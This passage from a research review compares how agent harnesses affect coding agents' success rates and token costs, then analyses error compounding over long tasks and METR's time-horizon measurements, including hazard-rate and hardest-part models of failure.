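|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 17.5 |
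| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 11.1 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 28.6 |
| The model company's own | 49.2 | 55.6 | Not tested |

Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but scored 30 points below it in PI. Each score comes from only one run per task, so small gaps mean little, but Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to PI (17 tasks) is hard to attribute to chance.

The transcripts suggest that much depended on whether the harness reported what had gone wrong, because the models began almost all repairs themselves. PI's shell has no default time limit, so on this benchmark and an easier one, 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished, and the model got no error message to react to. GPT did well in PI because it set its own time limit on most commands. OpenHands had a different weakness. It stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept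 sending an edit command with a required part missing.

### What the extra tokens cost

Harnesses differ more consistently in cost than in success rate, though not always in the expected direction. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success rate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

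A simple formula shows why an elaborate harness can be cheaper than a minimal one. Suppose that a harness sends P tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, and that each step adds h tokens to the transcript. Over n steps, the model reads about

nP + hn² / 2

tokens. P is about 16,600 for Claude Code and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. If each step added 600 tokens, mini-SWE-agent would use about 6.1 million tokens and Claude Code 5.0 million, because the number of steps enters as a square. In Liu and Han's tests, the lightest harness did use the most tokens with this model.

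Larger gaps in token use may partly reflect how harnesses count tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed by no more than 8 points across harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. The two harnesses took similar numbers of steps but reported their tokens differently. Goose's totals work out to fewer than 800 tokens per step, which is less than mini-SWE-agent sends in instructions alone. A harness that resends its transcript at every step can hardly use so few, so Goose's count probably left some tokens out.

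Arjmandi corrected a similar mistake. An early version of the study counted some stored input twice and reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness. The corrected figure is 1.3 to 1.6 times, but it is still uncertain. Because 58 runs with the Claude model left no usage record, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

### Planning, tools and memory

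Comparing complete products can't show which part made the difference. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness and changed one part at a time. They tested three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and one Mistral model in 176 settings. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved with a 128,000-token context window.

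| Model | Full harness | No planning tool | Shell as the only workspace tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3, 30 billion parameters | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron 3, 550 billion | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

The planning tool nearly doubled the smallest model's score. The share of that model's runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% to 28%. The 550-billion-parameter model and Mistral's model already kept going without the tool. For them, planning cut costs by about 30%, mostly by removing repeated checks after an edit, and any effect on accuracy was too small to detect.

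Tools for reading, searching and editing files helped the smallest model because it kept trying to call them even when they weren't available. The largest Nemotron did slightly better with the shell alone, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. The benefit of these tools depends on the task as well as the model's strength. With only the shell, Mistral's model scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified but 7 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks center on the command line.

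Compaction and similar ways of shortening the transcript mattered most when the context window was small. Averaged over the four models, they raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Nearly all of this gain came from keeping runs from stopping when the window filled up. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar benefit with a window of about 20,000 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

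In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for compaction. They added parts one at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested them on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The table shows the change in score in points.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
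| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compaction | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All the parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude Code used instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Planning brought small gains, while subagents with general roles, such as architecture design, lowered the scores.

The two results for compaction are consistent because the studies compared it with different alternatives. In Fan's tests with small context windows, an agent without compaction usually ran out of space and stopped. Hu's agents used an average of roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tokens per step, so they probably had room for the full history most of the time. For them, compaction removed details of the requirements that they still needed. With compaction, they also stopped after about half as many steps or fewer.

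The task-specific subagents seem to have helped by improving how the agent investigated the program it had to copy. Extra tool calls were useful only when they targeted something the agent needed to know. In one case, an agent in plain mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times without learning its main functions and passed 25% of the tests. With the full harness, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. In another case, the plain agent ran the original only 3 times, while the agent with the full harness ran it 45 times and did better.

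### Do stronger models need less help?

On ordinary software repairs, the gap between harnesses often shrinks as models improve. Hu and colleagues point out that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests on 300 repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the middle ones most. R1 gained little, probably because it couldn't use the extra features reliably, and V4-Pro didn't need them.

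Liu and Han found much the same with a top-end model, Claude Opus 5. They removed Claude Code's editing tools, then removed its shell, and then replaced all of Claude Code with a version from a year earlier. None of these changes moved the model's result on the 45 hard tasks by more than one task.

In the blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) looked for the same pattern in another company's tests of 13 models. Stronger models tended to lose less performance when moved from their own harness to one with only a shell. But general ability explained just 30% of the variation, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

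On less familiar work, stronger models can gain more from a harness. Only the strongest of the models Hu tested consistently gained from OpenCode on ProgramBench. Starace found that Opus was the most sensitive to the harness of the three Claude models on the harder GAIA questions, despite having predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive. One plausible explanation is that companies have trained models heavily on software repairs, so a strong model already knows how to do them and a harness can add little. Tasks that require many separate decisions leave more room for subagents and plans to help, but only a capable model can coordinate them.

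### More problems or more frequent success

A harness could help an agent solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only help it succeed more often on problems it could already solve sometimes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect expansion and the second elicitation. The researchers tested for both with pass@k, much as Yue and colleagues had done for reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Claude Opus 5 read the code and failures of earlier harnesses and proposed better ones for a smaller model, whose parameters never changed.

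On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case, the new harness raised a 20-billion-parameter model's success on a single attempt by 25 points. That put it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the original harness. But with 64 attempts each, the larger model solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%, only 3 points more than in its old harness. The smaller model still solved 49 of the 53 cases it could solve before, and it solved 7 new ones. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came from eliciting abilities the model already had.

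Expansion was more common when the harness controlled what information the model received. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched Wikipedia twice with the same question and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness used the result of the first search to write a better second search. It found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. More retries in the old harness were unlikely to find the page, just as longer thinking can't replace a test result.

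Such cases were too rare to make much difference to the share of HotpotQA's hard questions that the model could solve. With the original harness, it solved 70.7% of them at least once in 128 attempts, and with the optimized ones, between 70.7% and 73.2%. A larger model in the original harness solved 78.0%. When Kim and colleagues optimized a harness specifically for hard questions, single attempts succeeded more often, but no more questions were solved at least once. The optimized harnesses helped more on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. They raised the share of hard tasks solved at least once from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, about what the same model achieved in the original harness with more reasoning.

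Optimized harnesses can also be too specialized. The harness that did well on LawBench scored worse than the original on all three new sets of tasks when each model had 64 attempts. Its code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For some bank customers' questions, it chose a prompt that allowed several answers, suited to listing criminal charges, when only one answer was correct. This supports Gundlach's concern that harnesses built for one benchmark may not do as well elsewhere.

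### What is settled, and what would settle the rest

A bad match between model and harness can make an agent fail many tasks, for example when its context fills up, the harness discards an unfinished response, or the model keeps calling tools that don't exist. Mature harnesses running strong models on software repairs usually differ in average success rate by a few percentage points at most, and their ranking depends on the model. Costs can differ several-fold for the same success rate, but the most extreme ratios come from unusual baselines or doubtful token counts.

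Researchers still don't know how much an elaborate harness helps a strong model on long, open-ended work. A good test would run several sizes of one model family in both a minimal harness and a full one, with the same tools and spending limit. The tasks would need to be new to both the models and the harness developers, and each combination would need to be run more than once. The test would also need many tasks, because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number. If 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,800.

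The effect of training a model in a particular harness is harder to study. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Claude models do well in Claude Code partly because Anthropic can train them in it, but say their data can't show this. In Li's results, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A company could measure the effect properly by training two copies of the same base model, each in a different harness, and testing both copies in both harnesses.

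## Why do small errors not ruin long tasks?

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and any of them can go wrong. Yann LeCun turned this worry into a well-known argument, which he presented at a New York University debate in March 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

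P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. (Similar arithmetic helps explain why written steps made the small models of 2022 worse.)

The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are disputed. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so every token carries the same risk whatever came before it, and that errors can't be undone. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests that these assumptions may hold for a model writing without feedback but not for one working with a checker, which can reject a bad step and have the model try again.

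Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens or more and still answer correctly. If LeCun's formula applied to a chain of that length, even a 50% chance of success would require an error rate below 0.007% per token.

### Catching errors and making fewer

Suppose a check catches and fixes a share r of the errors as they happen. The formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If 1% of steps go wrong and the check catches 95% of those errors, only one step in 2,000 leaves an error behind. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds 61% of the time. If the check catches 99%, the task succeeds 90% of the time. Success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but far more slowly. (It levels off above zero in Dziri's formula, where a chain can recover many steps later.)

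Making fewer errors helps in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange LeCun's formula to find the number of steps H that a model can complete without a mistake with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of H steps when H is about 0.69 / e, where e is the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can finish at that success rate.

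| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A model whose accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9% can finish tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a single-step test rises by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues point out that progress can therefore seem to slow down on short benchmarks while the length of task that models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

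### When one error causes the next

Independence can also fail in a way that makes things worse than LeCun's formula suggests. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert's examples cover, they showed that its expected number of extra mistakes over T steps can be as high as about

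T² × ε

A program trained to copy an expert can make an early mistake that puts it in a situation the expert never got into, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. Its mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that means up to ten mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if the errors were unrelated. A language model also starts out by copying people's text, so it could have the same problem.

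Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. It answered without a chain of thought.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

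The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so the length of the text wasn't the problem for them. But the more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

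Reasoning models didn't have this problem. With their trained reasoning turned on, Qwen models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not eliminate the problem.

Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. But the setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when working on new ones. Deleting old turns from the history helped ordinary models too, so some of the benefit may come from removing earlier text.

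In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words when they answered directly. The reasoning model R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

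This task is much simpler than real work, and a network could in principle add many of the numbers in parallel. Still, ordinary models did make more errors after seeing their own mistakes, as feared. Training for reasoning largely removed this problem, at least on this task.

### A million steps without a mistake

A harness can prevent self-conditioning by giving each step to a fresh call that never reads the earlier work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used this method on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received a strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the new positions, which went to the next call.

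Each step also had a vote. The harness kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The table shows the resulting chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Lead required | Each answer right 99% of the time | Each answer right 99.9% of the time |
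|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 votes | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | Almost 100% |

The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with a thousand times as many steps needs only a few more votes per step. But each call has to do very little, because two calls that each made many moves would seldom produce exactly the same sequence, and the computation needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

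Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* tested the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps in two trial runs, and no step went wrong in both. In the full run, however, a few steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared mistakes, the paper discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

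The perfect run disproves any claim that a system built from an error-prone model must fail after enough steps. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether models could carry out a plan. Every move also had one correct answer, which a program could compare across votes. In ordinary work, two good answers may differ, and often nobody knows the steps in advance.

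### What a time horizon measures

METR measures agents' time horizons on tasks where they have to find the steps themselves. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure partly because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimated the time people need for each of 228 software tasks. Each task had instructions and a program that scored the result. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, timing people was impossible or gave too little valid data, so METR used an expert's estimate.

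Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times. METR fitted a curve to its results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is 50%. For GPT-4, it is about four minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI takes, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for five hours.

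Time horizons have been doubling faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that they historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In the November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues, it was 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

METR runs every model in a harness. Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own harness, so a poor harness probably isn't lowering its figures much.

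The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. The human completion times are uncertain, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks. That could change the doubling time as well as the horizons, but the public data can't show whether it happened.

Equal increases on the chart may also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on human time, instead of assuming the shape of the curve, and their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

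The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

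Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check, which helps training and lets a harness catch an agent's errors before they spread.

### Does the risk of failure stay the same?

In 2025, Toby Ord suggested that METR's results fit a version of LeCun's formula. The hazard rate is the chance that an attempt fails at the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet. If this rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. With T₅₀ as the 50% time horizon,

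P(success) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds 25% of the time, and one four times as long succeeds 6% of the time.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this hypothesis in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the hazard rate change:

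P(success) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most values were close to 0.6. At that value, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but about the same k. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

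The hazard rate can fall during long tasks even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, because attempts on harder tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly attempts on easier tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Then 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 9% of the remaining attempts fail in the sixth, even though each task's hazard rate stays constant.

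The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They include how long each task takes a human and whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong.

### Many small errors or one hard part

Jacob Hilton offers a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In Hilton's model, the whole task is as hard as its hardest part.

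To turn this into a formula, suppose the task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, and the AI model draws a number of values that represents its ability. The AI succeeds if it has the highest value. Every value is equally likely to be the highest, so

P(success) = ability / (ability + length) = 1 / (1 + t / T₅₀)

METR fits the same kind of curve, but the theory also predicts its steepness. Hilton measured the steepness for 14 AI models on a scale where the prediction is 1 and found values between 0.71 and 1.13. Most were slightly below 1, as one would expect if the human times were imprecise.

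The table compares the three formulas.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The last two formulas give the same success rate at four times the horizon, although one describes a falling risk of failure and the other a single obstacle. They differ most on short tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 24 minutes under Hilton's formula, but only up to about two minutes under the Weibull curve. In the fits to METR's data the gap is even larger, about twentyfold. Ord says the data do not show which curve is right and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Anyone who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time therefore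 can't rely on its 50% horizon.

The best remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If agents fail because of occasional slips, checks and votes should help a lot. If they fail because one part of the task is too hard for them, most votes on that part will be wrong, and only a more capable model or new information will help.

Hilton and Ord both expect the truth to be a mixture of their two models. The constant hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's model leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task. Claude Opus 4.6 never solved five of the 19 longest tasks in METR's older set, so difficulty mattered, but it solved ten others only some of the time, so chance mattered too.

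Running the same task several times could show how much hard steps and random slips each contribute to failure. If failed runs keep getting stuck at the same place, that part is probably too hard. If they go wrong in different places, random slips are the more likely cause.

### Dividing long projects

Cotra, whose forecast for 2026 was too low, argues that very long projects may not be much harder than moderately long ones, because they can be divided into smaller tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, since each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, but the parts still affect one another. A month of work divides fairly well, and people nearly always split a year of work into smaller pieces. Cotra compares such projects to an elementary school math test with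 a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred 30-second tasks.

If this is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the parts. Agents are cheap to run and do not tire, so they could also write far more documentation than a human team would.

Dividing a project into parts helps keep errors from accumulating when a reliable test shows whether each part works. If a project has 20 parts and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all of them on the first try is about one in a million. If it can test each part and repeat the ones that fail, it needs about 40 attempts on average across all the parts. Without such a test, a hidden fault in one part can break everything that depends on it.

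Cotra doubts that the approach will work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that no task list fully captures. Dividing a six-month project into tasks precise enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Agents have done best on projects with very exact specifications, such as writing a C compiler that would take a person weeks or months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a project's difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would exclude time added only because one person does everything.

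### Why real work lags behind the benchmark

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

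For the best models on September 1, the same method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. These larger ratios compare different models, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. A program has to be able to score benchmark tasks, so they tend to have clearer goals than ordinary work, with its vague requests and changing requirements. Some real requests may also be impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could make its 80% horizon very short. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has released less data, is far ahead of the other two companies. The expected horizons are extrapolated from other benchmarks, so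 the exact ratios deserve little weight.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's current pace, real work would be 18 months behind the benchmark if both improved equally fast. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October, so the gap was widening.

Another of OpenAI's figures is less discouraging. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company estimated that its agents' completion rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Under either Hilton's formula or the Weibull curve, that means the horizon doubled about every four and a half months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months.

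A success rate of 46% on such tasks still suggests a 50% horizon of only two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models, so the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to whether an agent will succeed.

OpenAI's employees choose which tasks to give their agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, which makes its trend easier to interpret but leaves out much of the work that companies want agents to do.
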